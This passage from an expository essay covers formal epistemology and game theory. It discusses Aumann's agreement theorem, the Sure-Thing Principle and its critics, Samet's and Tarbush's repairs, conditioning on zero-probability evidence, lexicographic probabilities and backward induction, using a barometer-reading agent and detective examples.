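2. Adding these equations over all her cells in M gives P(E and M) = q × P(M), so P(E given M) = q.
3. If it is also common knowledge that Ben's probability is r, the same addition over his cells gives P(E given M) = r.
4. So q = r.

In step 2, the proof moves from Ann's cells to their union. Her probability for E is 1/2 in {1, 2}, 1/2 in {3, 4}, and also 2/4 = 1/2 over all four states. Ann never has the information {1, 2, 3, 4}, but that is not a problem here, because P(E given M) is a ratio of two prior probabilities, which is defined whether or not anyone could ever hold it as a belief.

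### From probabilities to decisions

Cave (1983) and Bacharach (1985) independently replaced the probabilities with decisions of any kind. Bonanno and Nehring (1997), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, a survey with the same title as Aumann's paper, retell a story that Aumann credited to Bacharach. A chief of police puts two detectives, Alice and Bob, on a murder case and forbids them to share information. They went to the same police school, so they would draw the same conclusions from the same clues. The night before they must decide, they meet in the locker room and tell each other whom they plan to arrest, but not why. Their plans are now common knowledge, so by the theorem they will arrest the same person.

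What the detectives learned at school is a *decision function* D, a map from sets of states, read as bodies of information, to decisions. A detective whose cell is C does D(C). The action function A has a value only for each observation that its agent could make, whereas Bacharach's D also has values for other sets of states. The theorem has two premises:

- *Like-mindedness*: both people have the same D.
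- The *Sure-Thing Principle*: if D gives the same decision x for each of several sets that don't overlap, it also gives x for their union.

The second premise sounds like common sense. If Alice would arrest the butler whether a blood stain turned out to be type A, B, AB or O, she should arrest him without having the stain tested.

The proof is the same as Aumann's, except that it uses the Sure-Thing Principle where his uses addition. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice does x and Bob does y. All of Alice's cells within M yield x, so D(M) = x. Likewise, all of Bob's cells within M yield y, so D(M) = y. D has only one value at M, so x = y. Aumann's theorem is the special case in which the decision is to state the probability of E.

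The sets must not overlap, because otherwise conditional probabilities would violate the principle. The event {1, 4} has probability 1/2 given {1, 2} and 1/2 given {1, 3}, but 1/3 given {1, 2, 3}, because the two sets share state 1. With this restriction, as Cave observed, the principle holds for conditional probabilities, for expectations and for acts that maximize expected utility. An agent that chooses the way the barometer agent does will therefore satisfy it.

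The name comes from Savage, whose example was a businessman thinking of buying a property. He would buy if he knew that one party would win the next election, and he would buy if he knew that the other would, so he buys without knowing. He doesn't know the result when he decides, but he will once the votes are in. Ann, by contrast, has the finer information in every state, and the principle assigns her a decision for a situation in which she lacks it, which never occurs.

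### A state of knowledge that does not exist

In 1990, Moses and Nachum objected that both premises evaluate D at information the agent can't have. Tarbush reproduces their two short proofs in *Counterfactuals in "agreeing to disagree" type results* (2016).

For the Sure-Thing Principle, they showed that a union of two or more cells is never itself a cell, because different cells of a partition have no state in common. For example, a cell that contained {1, 2} and another state would share states with the cell {1, 2}, so the two would have to be the same cell.

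Like-mindedness has a similar problem, because it requires Ann's decision function to have a value at Ben's cell {1, 2, 3}, which is not one of hers. The problem is absent only when a set is a cell for both people. Whenever the true state lies in such a set, it is common knowledge between them that it does, because no chain of cells leads out of the set. In every other case, the claim that Ann would do what Ben does if she had his information presupposes that she could have it.

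*Agreeing to disagree with generalised decision functions* (Tarbush 2011) shows why we can't simply add {1, 2, 3, 4} to Ann's list of inputs on the grounds that she could have been less well informed. Suppose a coin lies in a box. Ann looks in and sees which side is up, while Ben sees only that she looks. Her cells are {heads} and {tails}, and his only cell is {heads, tails}. In both states, Ben knows that Ann knows which side is up, so anyone whose information is {heads, tails} knows this about Ben. If Ann had that information, she would know that Ben knows that she knows which side is up. Nobody can know something false, so she would know which side is up, but {heads, tails} doesn't let her tell heads from tails.

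The contradiction arises because the states specify both how the coin landed and what each person knows, including Ann. Taking the union removes Ann's information about how the coin landed but keeps the fact that she knows how it landed.

Samet (2010) gives a general reason, with a short proof, in *Agreeing to disagree*: in a partition structure, nobody knows strictly less in one state than in another.

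1. Suppose Ann knows some fact f in state s but not in state t. She seems to know less in t.
2. Her cell at t contains a state in which f is false. She has this same cell in every state within it, so she fails to know f in all of them. In t, therefore, she knows that she doesn't know f.
3. In s she does know f. It is false there that she doesn't know f, so she can't know that she doesn't.
4. So in t she knows something that she doesn't know in s.

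Let f be "the state is 1 or 2". In state 1 Ann knows f. In state 3 she doesn't know f, but she knows that she doesn't, which she could not know in state 1. Every loss of knowledge comes with a gain, because in a partition a person who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't. The Sure-Thing Principle is supposed to be about a person becoming more ignorant, but in a partition no one knows strictly less in one state than in another. Moses and Nachum wrote that taking the union of two states of knowledge "simply does not result in a state of knowledge at all".

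### Columbo and Maigret

They also constructed a case in which two detectives with the same training do agree to disagree, which Bonanno and Nehring retell. The culprit is A, B or C. Both detectives follow three rules:

- If you know who did it, indict that person.
- If you have ruled out exactly one suspect, arrest whichever of the other two comes first in the alphabet, for further questioning.
- If you have ruled out nobody, arrest nobody.

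Columbo has ruled out C and knows nothing else. Maigret has no clues. Columbo announces that he will arrest A. Maigret can infer that Columbo has ruled out B or C, but not which, so he still can't rule out anyone and arrests nobody. Their decisions become common knowledge and remain different.

If the only states are "A did it", "B did it" and "C did it", the rules satisfy the Sure-Thing Principle. The only two sets that lead to the same decision, {A, B} and {A, C}, overlap, so the principle does not apply to them. But describing what the detectives know about each other takes four states, because if A is guilty, Columbo could have ruled out either B or C.

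| State | Culprit | Suspect Columbo has ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| α | A | C |
| β | B | C |
| γ | A | B |
| δ | C | B |

Columbo's cells are now {α, β} and {γ, δ}. He arrests A in both, and they don't overlap, so the principle requires him to arrest A on their union too, but the third rule prescribes no arrest there. Whether the same rules satisfy the principle therefore depends on how finely one describes the states. Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem*, draws the same conclusion about agreement theorems that use the principle in this form.

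The union is Maigret's information. It includes that Columbo has ruled out either B or C, but not which. To have exactly this information, Columbo would have to know that he had ruled out one of them without knowing which. He can't, because his information forms a partition, so he always knows what he knows.

But he could know that *Maigret* had ruled out B or C without knowing which. This would put him in Maigret's position with the roles exchanged. Tarbush (2011), in *Agreement theorems with interactive information*, separates these two senses of "the same information". In the first, two people have the same information if they know the same propositions, including the same propositions about Columbo. In the second, they have the same information if what they know matches after their names are swapped. The second sense seems closer to what a police school could teach, since a rule such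 as "defer to a partner who has seen more" has to work for either partner. But if like-mindedness is defined using the second sense, the usual agreement theorems generally fail when decisions depend on what people know about each other.

Several authors have tried to save the theorem. Moses and Nachum let decisions depend only on the "relevant" part of a person's information, which they extract with a map from sets of states to relevant information. Their version needs a stronger Sure-Thing Principle that also covers overlapping cases, and Tarbush objects that it is not always obvious how to find a suitable map. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, offer a formulation that avoids the flaw. According to Tarbush, their formulation requires decisions to depend only on basic facts such as the weather, not on what people know about each other's knowledge. This excludes some ordinary choices,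 such as that of a client who is willing to pay an analyst for advice only if the client knows that the analyst is better informed.

Samet and Tarbush took another route. Each found somebody who does have the information in the union.

### Samet's less informed colleague

Samet compared two people in the same state instead of one person in two states. This comparison works with partitions because one person knows at least as much as another in a given state if the first person's cell lies inside the second's. His *interpersonal sure-thing principle* is that if i knows that j knows at least as much as i does, and also knows that j's decision is d, then i's decision is d too.

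In his version of the detective story, Bob works on the case with Alice until five o'clock and then goes home, while Alice keeps working into the night. Bob doesn't know what she finds, but he knows she has all his evidence and perhaps more. If he also learns whom she will arrest, he can reason that he would have made the same decision with her evidence, since they use the same methods. He therefore arrests the same person.

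Here Bob answers an input counterfactual without knowing the input, which is what Alice observed. He infers the value of his own function at that input from her decision. This reasoning assumes that Bob could have had Alice's information, an assumption that Moses and Nachum attacked. The formal principle doesn't assume this, because it refers only to what Bob knows and what each of them does. Samet proves from it that two people who know the same things in a state make the same decision there. The principle therefore yields a form of like-mindedness without a function D defined on arbitrary sets.

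The principle alone is too weak for an agreement theorem, because it can hold without ever applying. Suppose Ann's information partition has the cells {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Ben's has the cells {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Neither knows at least as much as the other in any state, so the principle never applies. Ann could therefore always do x and Ben always do y without violating it, even if this were common knowledge.

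Samet therefore adds a third person, an *epistemic dummy*, who in every state knows no more than anyone else does. In the story he is detective E.P. Dummy, who gets all his information from television. Samet's assumption of *expandability* requires that the dummy could be given some decision function so that the interpersonal principle still holds for the enlarged group. The example just given fails this assumption, because a dummy who can't tell any of the four states apart would know that both Ann and Ben were better informed, and the principle would require him to do both x and y.

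The general proof works in the same way.

1. Give the dummy the partition whose cells are the sets M, the finest one that is coarser than everyone else's.
2. The dummy then knows a fact exactly when it is common knowledge among the others.
3. If everyone's decisions are common knowledge, the dummy knows each decision, and also knows that each person is at least as well informed.
4. By the interpersonal principle, the dummy's decision equals each of theirs. The dummy makes only one decision, so theirs are all the same.

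The set M was nobody's information in Bacharach's proof, but it is now a cell of a participant, the dummy. With Aumann's original pair, this cell is {1, 2, 3, 4}, and the dummy gives E a probability of 1/2. He knows that Ann is better informed and says 1/2, and he agrees with her. He doesn't know whether Ben says 1/3 or 1, so the principle requires nothing of him regarding Ben.

For expandability, Samet assumes that the others' decisions stay the same when the dummy arrives, even though they acquire new knowledge, at least about him. He calls this assumption demanding but argues that it becomes plausible for a dummy, since learning that a man with only a television set has joined the case gives nobody a reason to change whom they arrest. With expandability, decisions may depend on what people know about each other, which, as Tarbush points out, earlier versions of the theorem had to exclude.

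Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, later showed that the sure-thing principle can be formulated in terms of knowledge in two equivalent ways. One is a rule he calls "follow the knowledgeable". The other compares whole bodies of knowledge, and he extends it to cases where neither person knows more than the other. The extended principle is equivalent to the impossibility of agreeing to disagree.

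### Tarbush's added states

Tarbush kept the comparison within one person and added states in which that person really is more ignorant. In his example, a woman knows whether it is very sunny or raining heavily, and she takes an umbrella in both cases, for shade or for shelter. By the Sure-Thing Principle, she should also take it if she knew only that it was one or the other. The original structure has just two states, "sun" and "rain", and she doesn't have only that information in either of them.

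Adding an ordinary observation doesn't solve the problem. If the glass of a barometer could fog up, for example, the agent couldn't read the needle, but it would see that the glass was fogged. Its information would then be that the glass is fogged and the needle is at "low" or "high". This is a new cell alongside the old ones, not their union. By Samet's argument, the agent would know something in this cell that it didn't know in the others.

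Tarbush instead changes the *accessibility relation*, which links each state to the states that a person considers possible there. In the original structure, "sun" links only to "sun", and "rain" only to "rain". He adds two states, sun* and rain*, and links each to both "sun" and "rain". No state links to sun* or rain*, not even those states themselves.

With several people, the recipe covers every person i, every union U of two or more of i's cells, and every original state s. For each combination there is a new state s*, with these links:

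- At s*, person i considers exactly the states in U possible.
- At s*, everyone else considers possible what they consider possible at s.
- Nobody considers any of the new states possible, in any state.

In Aumann's example, Ann's cells have one union, {1, 2, 3, 4}, so she gets four new states. Ben also gets four. At Ann's new state 1*, she considers all four original states possible and gives E a probability of 1/2. Her probability at the union is now a belief she holds at some state in the model.

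Tarbush proves that Ann is "just" more ignorant at 1*. There she believes exactly the events that she believes in both {1, 2} and {3, 4}. She is also *secretly* more ignorant, because Ben still considers 1, 2 and 3 possible and still believes that she can tell {1, 2} from {3, 4}. Secrecy matters because Savage's principle was about one person deciding alone. If the others noticed Ann's ignorance, they might behave differently, which would give her a new reason to change her decision.

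These links make some beliefs false. At sun*, the woman believes that the state is "sun" or "rain", but it is neither. She can tell what the weather is in both of those states, so at sun* she wrongly believes that she can tell. Two standard properties of knowledge fail there: that whatever a person knows is true, and that a person who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't. Samet's proof relied on both, so it no longer applies, and "more ignorant" now has a meaning. The contradiction about the coin in the box likewise disappears, because at the added state Ann falsely believes that she knows which side is up.

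This ignorance is odd because the woman at sun* believes she already knows the weather, so she would see no point in looking out of the window. People who don't know whether it is sunny or raining usually notice, and they look. Savage's businessman, too, is aware that he doesn't know who will win. So the added states fit decisions such as taking an umbrella better than decisions about whether to find something out.

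After adding the new states, Tarbush restates both premises. The Sure-Thing Principle now applies only to unions of a person's own cells, and like-mindedness requires two people to decide alike only on sets that are possible information for both. The domain of each person's decision function is exactly the sets that person believes in some state, original or added, so the domain check succeeds. The proof is unchanged. M is a union of cells for both people, so it lies in both domains. The Sure-Thing Principle gives each person's decision at M, and like-mindedness makes the two decisions equal. The added states give the decision at M an interpretation, but Tarbush concedes that the proof doesn't need them.

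He changed his mind about that interpretation. In the 2011 paper on interactive information, which used a single added state for the whole group, he read the ignorance as a private thought experiment about what one would do if one knew less. Tarbush (2013), in *Agreeing on decisions*, still described an agent who imagines herself to be secretly more ignorant. By 2016 he had rejected this reading and argued that the agent is actually more ignorant at the added state, and that such states are counterfactual only from the modeller's point of view, since nobody considers them possible. He also found the principle less convincing on the older reading. It seems right that the woman should take an umbrella when she doesn't know whether it is sunny or raining, but less clear that she should take one when she only imagines not knowing.

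Under the later reading, the agent can still answer the question without relying on an outside observer, because an agent can know what it would do in a state it has ruled out, just as the barometer agent knows A(low) on a "high" morning. Tarbush shows that for unions containing the actual state, his structure can agree with a more general theory by Halpern (1999). In that theory, statements of the form "if the agent had considered this possible, it would have known that" are true or false at ordinary states. At "sun", the woman can therefore know what she would believe if she couldn't tell sun from rain, although she is certain that she can.

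### What each repair assumes

| | Samet | Tarbush |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the information in the union | an added colleague | the same person, in an added state |
| Beliefs | always true, and people know what they don't know | can be false in the added states, where ignorance can go unnoticed |
| What links the decisions of different people | each follows a better informed colleague whose decision they know | all decide alike on information they could share |
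| What must stay the same | the others' decisions, when the colleague arrives | the others' information, when the person becomes ignorant |
| Use for a single person | none | the Sure-Thing Principle applies as before |

The last row matters most for the question of what an agent would do on other information. Samet's repair replaces the agent's own behaviour on less information with the behaviour of another agent who really has less. If the barometer agent asks what it would do knowing only that the reading is "low or high", the closest equivalent in Samet's framework is what a colleague with the same prior and no barometer does, which is take the umbrella. In Tarbush's approach, the agent itself takes the umbrella, in a state where it can't tell the readings apart but believes it can.

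Columbo and Maigret's disagreement is not a counterexample to either new theorem, because their rules violate the premises of both. Maigret can't distinguish any of the four states, so he is an epistemic dummy. He knows that Columbo is at least as well informed and will arrest A, so by Samet's principle he should arrest A too, but he arrests nobody. Tarbush's approach adds a state in which Columbo's information is all four states. The Sure-Thing Principle requires Columbo to arrest A there, while like-mindedness requires him to arrest nobody, as Maigret does.

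It is harder to say whether the detectives are being unreasonable. Maigret knows that the rules he shares with Columbo lead to A's arrest on any evidence Columbo might have, which seems like a good reason for Maigret to arrest A. A defender of the rules could answer that a detective should arrest people based only on what he has personally ruled out. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't give that answer, because an act that is best in every cell is also best on the union of the cells, whether or not the agent could ever learn which cell is the true one.

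## What to believe after an observation that had probability zero

The barometer agent sets B(low) by *conditioning* its prior on the reading. Good arguments support setting B this way before any reading arrives, but they don't constrain B at readings that had probability zero.

### Conditioning as a plan

In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) distinguishes three versions of the rule. *Actual* conditionalization governs the beliefs an agent adopts after getting its evidence. *Plan* conditionalization governs the responses it endorses for every piece of evidence it might get, and *dispositional* conditionalization governs the responses it is disposed to make. B describes the agent's dispositions, which can differ from its plans. An agent might plan to give rain probability 0.75 after observing "low" but be disposed to panic and give it 0.95. Pettigrew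 takes the main arguments for conditioning to apply directly to plans and dispositions, and only indirectly to actual beliefs. The case for B(high) therefore comes from comparing whole functions, including their values at "low".

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, proved that conditioning is the unique updating rule that maximizes expected epistemic utility, a measure of how good an agent's beliefs are given the truth. Accuracy is the usual example. Suppose the agent gives rain the probability x, and its error is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it stays dry. If it plans to believe x on "low" and y on "high", its total error over the 100 mornings is

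30(1 − x)² + 10x² + 10(1 − y)² + 50y².

Only the first two terms contain x, and their sum is smallest at x = 30/40. The sum of the other two is smallest at y = 10/60. These values are the conditional probabilities of rain given "low" and "high", and they give a total error of 15.8. An agent that ignored the barometer and always believed 0.4 would have an error of 24, and one that became certain of rain on "low" and of dry weather on "high" would have an error of 20. The general proof also splits the sum by cells and finds the best belief in each.

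The result depends on how one measures error. Greaves and Wallace's proof requires a *strictly proper* measure, one by which every probability function has a higher expected accuracy than any other when the expectation is calculated with that function. Squared error has this property, but plain distance from the truth does not. With plain distance, the "low" terms become 30(1 − x) + 10x, which is smallest at x = 1, so the agent would do best to become certain. The proof also assumes that the agent should maximize expected accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, Campbell-Moore and Salow replaced that assumption with a rule that takes risk into account and derived a different updating norm.

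Pettigrew's own concern is the assumption that a rule allows only one response to each piece of evidence. In his example, a meteorologist thinks a hurricane has hit Panama City (60 per cent), Pensacola (20), Mobile (15) or Biloxi (5), and a friend is about to tell her whether it hit Florida. If it did, conditioning gives 75 per cent for Panama City and 25 for Pensacola. A looser rule might allow either 70 and 30 or 80 and 20. Since her conditional probabilities are an average of the two, she could treat whichever response she makes as further evidence. Pettigrew finds that one of the four arguments he examines needs the single-response assumption, and that the other three work without it only if they are amended in a particular way. A deterministic agent satisfies the assumption by definition.

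### When the agent may misread its evidence

The barometer calculation assumed that the agent reads "low" exactly when the needle is at "low". Suppose the hall is dark and the agent misreads the needle one morning in ten, whatever the weather. It then takes the needle to be at "low" on 28 rainy mornings (27 correctly and 1 by mistake) and 14 dry ones (9 correctly and 5 by mistake). Conditioning on the needle being at "low" still gives 0.75, but the most accurate belief is 28/42, or about 0.67.

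Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proved the general result that an agent that learns P maximizes expected accuracy by conditioning on the proposition that it learned P. This agrees with conditioning on P only if the agent is certain beforehand that it will learn P if and only if P is true.

That certainty can also fail when the agent makes no mistakes. Schoenfield imagines a listener who turns on the radio and learns that it is raining in Singapore, which could have been true without her hearing about it. Suppose that out of 100 days, it rains there heavily on 20 and lightly on another 20, and the station mentions the rain on 16 of the heavy days and 4 of the light ones. The probability of heavy rain is 0.5 given that it rains, but 0.8 given that the listener learned of rain from the radio. Schoenfield considers the reply that the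 listener really learns something about her own experience, which she can't miss, and answers that people do miss features of their experience, such as a reporter's accent.

For a belief function, her result implies that the cell for o should contain the states in which the agent receives o, even if o's content is false in some of them, because the input o is whatever reaches the agent. The encyclopedia mentions Gallow's worry that an agent may be unable to carry out such a plan if its evidence leaves open that it received different evidence. The worry seems more serious for a person who has to identify the evidence before responding than for a program that runs B on whatever input it receives.

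### Imaginary results

So far B has followed from the prior, but the statistician I. J. Good also reasoned from B to the prior. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), he considered an experiment on extrasensory perception in which chance alone would produce success half the time. Someone might announce beforehand that no result, however improbable by chance, would convince them, and then begin to doubt this after seeing such a result. Good advised imagining a great many possible results first, and choosing a prior that would leave one consistent whichever of them occurred. He added that this was the theory and that it "might be very difficult".

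Good called this the device of "imaginary results", according to *Can You change Your Bayesian prior?* (2015), a blog post on the philosophy of statistics. *I need help*, a forum post, describes a version by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, in which one imagines evidence that would leave one undecided and works back to the prior. His example is a Mr Smith who claims to be telepathic. Suppose Mr Smith guesses which of ten cards someone has drawn, and a telepath would always be right. Each correct guess then multiplies the odds of telepathy by ten. A person who would be undecided after six correct guesses must have started at odds of one to a million, and should give telepathy odds of only one to a thousand after three. If three correct guesses would bring them to one in ten, their imagined reactions are inconsistent, and at least one has to change.

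Statisticians use the device to obtain priors from experts. *Priors from Envisioned Posterior Judgments* (2024) presents a method for clinical trials in which experts say what they would conclude from hypothetical trial data. They give only point estimates, not how certain they would be. Suppose an expert expects half of all patients to recover, and says she would raise this to 75 per cent if ten out of ten recovered in a trial. Her answers fit a prior equivalent to having already seen five recoveries and five failures, since (5 + 10) / (10 + 10) = 0.75. That prior implies an estimate of 25/30, or 83 per cent, after twenty recoveries out of twenty. If she says 95 per cent, the prior doesn't represent her beliefs. The paper calls such agreement between prior and posterior the "litmus test" of an elicited prior, and notes that existing methods never apply it. An earlier paper, *A Comparison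 of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution*, simulated experts' errors and found that a method based on Good's device appeared less sensitive to them than an existing method.

The test matters even to an agent that never receives the imagined data. The 2015 blog post quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, who argues that if some result would make you want to change your prior, the prior was wrong for all the other results too. So an agent that has read "high" can find a fault in B(high) by asking what it would have believed if it had read "low".

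### Zero divided by zero

Suppose the needle could drop off the bottom of the scale, either in a deep storm with rain or on a dry day when a spring has broken. Neither occurred in the 100 mornings used to form the agent's prior, so both states have probability zero.

To condition on "off the scale", the agent needs a number x such that

P(rain and off the scale) = x × P(off the scale).

Both probabilities are zero, so the equation becomes 0 = x × 0, which is true for every x. Expected accuracy doesn't determine x either, because the new reading adds 0(1 − x)² + 0x² to the total error, which is zero whatever the agent plans to believe. In the encyclopedia's statement of Greaves and Wallace's theorem, the most accurate plans are exactly the conditionalizing ones, meaning those that condition wherever the evidence has positive probability. Infinitely many plans qualify here, one for each x.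 Schoenfield's update plans cover only propositions that the agent gives some chance of learning, so they contain no entry for the new reading.

A betting argument for conditioning also fails to constrain x. Pettigrew reports Bruno de Finetti's theorem that an agent following any other deterministic rule can face two decisions, one before the evidence and one after, in which its choices leave it worse off in every state than another pair of choices would have. But changing x affects choices only in states of probability zero, and a plan that conditions everywhere else can't leave the agent worse off in every state.

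One might tell the agent never to assign probability zero. In the discussion with Good, George Barnard objected that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain the data. Savage replied that one can always complete the list with a catch-all, "something else", and give it a small probability. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else". Savage conceded that such probabilities are likely to be especially vague, but he thought this did no harm as long as one assumes the catch-all is false.

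That is a fair answer for "low" and "high". But when the needle leaves the scale, only the catch-all remains, and the agent needs the numbers that Savage called vague. Giving "something else" a small positive probability lets the agent do the division, but the result depends on how it splits that probability between the storm and the broken spring. One also cannot always avoid zero probabilities. Halpern (2018) points out in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* that they play a critical role in game theory, where a player may have to consider positions that its own strategy rules out.

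### Two sets of trembles

A *tremble* is a tiny probability given temporarily to an event that had probability zero. We calculate the resulting beliefs, then let the trembles shrink to zero. Let ε be a small positive number, and suppose two agents have the prior from the barometer example.

The first agent gives the storm a tremble of ε and the broken spring a tremble of ε². It scales down its other probabilities slightly to make room. Its probability of rain when the needle is off the scale is

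ε / (ε + ε²) = 1 / (1 + ε).

This is 0.990 when ε is 0.01 and 0.999 when ε is 0.001. It approaches 1 as ε shrinks because the second tremble's probability goes to 0 faster than the first's, so in the limit the agent is certain of the storm.

The second agent gives the storm probability ε and the broken spring probability 3ε. After the observation, its probability for the storm is ε / (ε + 3ε) = 1/4 however small ε is, so this is also the limit as ε goes to 0, and the broken spring gets the remaining 3/4.

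The payoffs for taking and leaving the umbrella are the same as before.

| Needle off the scale | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trembles (storm, broken spring) | ε, ε² | ε, 3ε |
| Probability of rain in the limit | 1 | 1/4 |
| Worth of taking | 7 | 7 |
| Worth of leaving | 0 | 7.5 |
| Best act | take | leave |

In the limit, the two agents have the same prior, respond to "low" and "high" in the same way and have policies worth 7.8 ex ante. They differ only in what they would believe and do if the needle left the scale. With trembles of ε and kε, the agent leaves the umbrella at home whenever k is greater than 7/3, because the probability of rain, 1/(1 + k), is then below the threshold of 0.3.

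### Conditional probability as the starting point

The trembles are a way of calculating the missing entry. A *conditional probability system* writes it down directly. Instead of defining conditional probabilities as ratios, it starts with a function μ(V | U), the probability of V given U, for a chosen set of conditions U. Halpern traces this approach to Karl Popper and de Finetti in the 1930s, and credits the following three axioms essentially to Alfréd Rényi (1955):

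- Given U, the probability of U is 1.
- Given U, the probabilities of events that can't occur together add up.
- If V is part of X and X is part of U, then μ(V | U) = μ(V | X) × μ(X | U).

The third axiom replaces the ratio formula. When X has positive probability given U, it gives the same answer. When U contains every state and X is "off the scale", it reduces to 0 = μ(V | X) × 0, so μ(rain | off the scale) can be any number from 0 to 1.

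The prior doesn't supply that number, but once the agent has it, the third axiom requires ordinary conditioning from then on. Suppose the second agent, having seen the needle off the scale, also hears thunder, which it expects in every such storm and on a third of the dry days with a broken spring. The prior probability of this combination is also zero. But given "off the scale", the storm with thunder and the broken spring with thunder each have probability 1/4, so the agent must now assign rain a probability of 1/2.

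A *Popper function* is a conditional probability system whose set of conditions must satisfy three rules. Every condition must be an event to which the function assigns probabilities. Any such event that contains a permitted condition must also be permitted. And if V has a probability above zero given U, the agent must be able to condition on U and V together. The second rule makes "low or off the scale" a permitted condition, although no reading gives the agent exactly that information. Moses and Nachum raised the same difficulty about decision functions. Battigalli and Siniscalchi, whose work on games Halpern cites, avoid it by allowing only information sets as conditions.

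### Hypotheses in reserve

A *lexicographic probability system*, which Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel developed in 1991, is a sequence of probability functions μ₀, μ₁, μ₂ and so on. The first is the ordinary prior, and Halpern suggests thinking of the others as an agent's fallback hypotheses about how the world works. After an observation, the agent drops every function that gave it probability zero and conditions the rest on it. If the agent's current hypothesis is dropped, it moves on to the first one that remains.

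The first agent has the prior as μ₀, certainty of the storm as μ₁ and certainty of the broken spring as μ₂. When the needle leaves the scale, the agent discards μ₀ and uses μ₁. The second agent needs only one distribution besides its prior, a μ₁ that gives the storm probability 1/4 and the broken spring 3/4.

An agent of this kind compares acts using the first function and uses the later ones only to break ties. The later functions can matter even when nothing surprising has happened. In Halpern's example, μ₀ gives two states equal probability, while μ₁ gives the first state probability 1. The agent prefers a bet that pays 1 on the first state to a bet that pays 1 on the second, but any increase in the second prize reverses the preference. No conditional probability system on those two states produces these preferences.

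The barometer agent can benefit in the same way. Suppose it also owns a raincoat, worth 7 in the rain and 8 on a dry day. When the reading is off the scale, the first agent is certain of rain, so the raincoat and the umbrella are equally good by μ₁. It then uses μ₂ to break the tie and takes the raincoat. If it had only a conditional probability of 1 for rain, it would have no reason to prefer either one.

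One can also combine the sequence into a single function, μ₀ + εμ₁, where ε is an *infinitesimal*, a positive number smaller than every positive real number. "Off the scale" then has a positive probability, so one can divide by it. Halpern proves that with finitely many states, lexicographic systems and probabilities with infinitesimals can represent the same comparisons of expected value. With infinitely many states, probabilities with infinitesimals can represent more of these comparisons.

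### Trembles in games

David Kreps and Robert Wilson built trembles into a theory of games in 1982. Their *sequential equilibrium* consists of a strategy for each player and that player's beliefs at each of its information sets, including those that play never reaches. Each strategy must be best given the beliefs. The beliefs must also be *consistent*, meaning that some sequence of strategies approaches the equilibrium strategies while the beliefs calculated from it by Bayes' rule approach the equilibrium beliefs. Throughout the sequence, every player makes every possible move with positive probability, so Bayes' rule applies at every information set.

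The trembles here are probabilities of making a move by mistake, so the power of ε reflects how many mistakes a position requires. If one position requires a single mistake of probability ε, and another requires two independent mistakes, each with probability ε, the second has a probability of about ε². The first barometer agent's beliefs would make sense in the same way if the needle could leave the scale on a dry day only after two independent faults.

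Consistency requires a single sequence of trembles to account for the beliefs at every information set, a restriction that is absent when each zero-probability observation has its own separate entry. But it doesn't determine how large the trembles are. If each of the two faults has probability ε and the storm has probability ε²/3, the storm again ends up with probability 1/4. In the barometer example, we can get any probability of rain from 0 to 1 by choosing suitable trembles.

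Somebody could therefore know the agent's prior, its payoffs and everything it does on "low" and "high", and still not know what it would do if the needle left the scale. To work that out, they would need the full belief function or something equivalent, such as the agent's reserve hypotheses or the relative sizes of its trembles. Good's method can help to find these. If the agent imagines the needle off the scale and judges that it would then give rain a probability of 1/4, that judgment implies that its tremble for the broken spring is three times its tremble for the storm. Savage had remarked in the same discussion that, for anyone who takes consistency seriously, it is "equally legitimate to argue in either direction" between initial and final probabilities. For an observation with probability zero, though, the agent can't check its answer against the prior, because every answer is consistent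 with the prior.

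## What a player would do at a point its own strategy rules out

In a game, a player's own choices can give an observation probability zero, whereas the agent with the barometer doesn't cause the storm or broken spring that sends the needle off the scale. Suppose Ann moves first and can either stop the game or let it continue, in which case she may get to move again later. If her strategy is to stop, she will never make the later move, but her strategy must still specify one.

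When we ask what Ann would do at her later move, we change the input to her function and should leave the function itself fixed. But that function returns "stop" at her first move, so play can reach the later one only if she has a different function or fails to do what hers returns. Someone who has her strategy in writing can ignore this and look up what it lists for the later move, but an opponent who sees Ann continue has to work out why she did so before he makes his own move.

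### Instructions that nobody will carry out

Game theorists can't judge the moves that do occur without the entry for Ann's later move. Whether Ann should stop depends on what her opponent Bob would do if she went on, which depends on what he thinks she would do next. Stalnaker (1996) makes the general point in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that deliberation has to cover situations the agent knows will never come about.

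In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) argued that the usual interpretation of a strategy is inconsistent with how game theorists apply the term. If a strategy were just a plan of action, Ann would have no reason to plan for a point she has decided to avoid. Rubinstein instead read an equilibrium strategy as a plan together with the considerations that make it optimal. In Ann's case, these include what Bob believes she would do if she went on, so the entry for her later move can represent what he expects her to do rather than what she intends. Bob could expect her to stop at a point where her action function returns "go on", and neither of them would discover the mismatch if play never reached that point.

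### A game with three moves

In their lecture slides *Epistemic Game Theory*, Pacuit and Roy (2012) present a game in which Ann moves at points 1 and 3 and Bob moves at point 2. At each point, the player can stop the game or go on.

| Point | Player | Ann gets if play stops here | Bob gets if play stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Bob | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Ann | 0 | 0 |

If nobody stops, both get 3.

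*Backward induction* solves such a game starting from the end. At point 3, Ann goes on, because 3 is more than 0. Bob expects this, so he goes on at point 2, because 3 is more than 1. Ann expects that, so she goes on at point 1, because 3 is more than 2. Both players get 3, the best outcome for each of them.

Nevertheless, both players can be rational, and this can be common knowledge, even if Ann stops at point 1. Suppose she expects Bob to stop at point 2. Going on would then get her 1 instead of 2, so she is right to stop. If Bob knows she expects this and she goes on anyway, he would see her make a move that she expects to leave her with less money. He might conclude that she is prone to mistakes and could make another at point 3, which would leave him with 0. So he would stop at point 2, as she expected.

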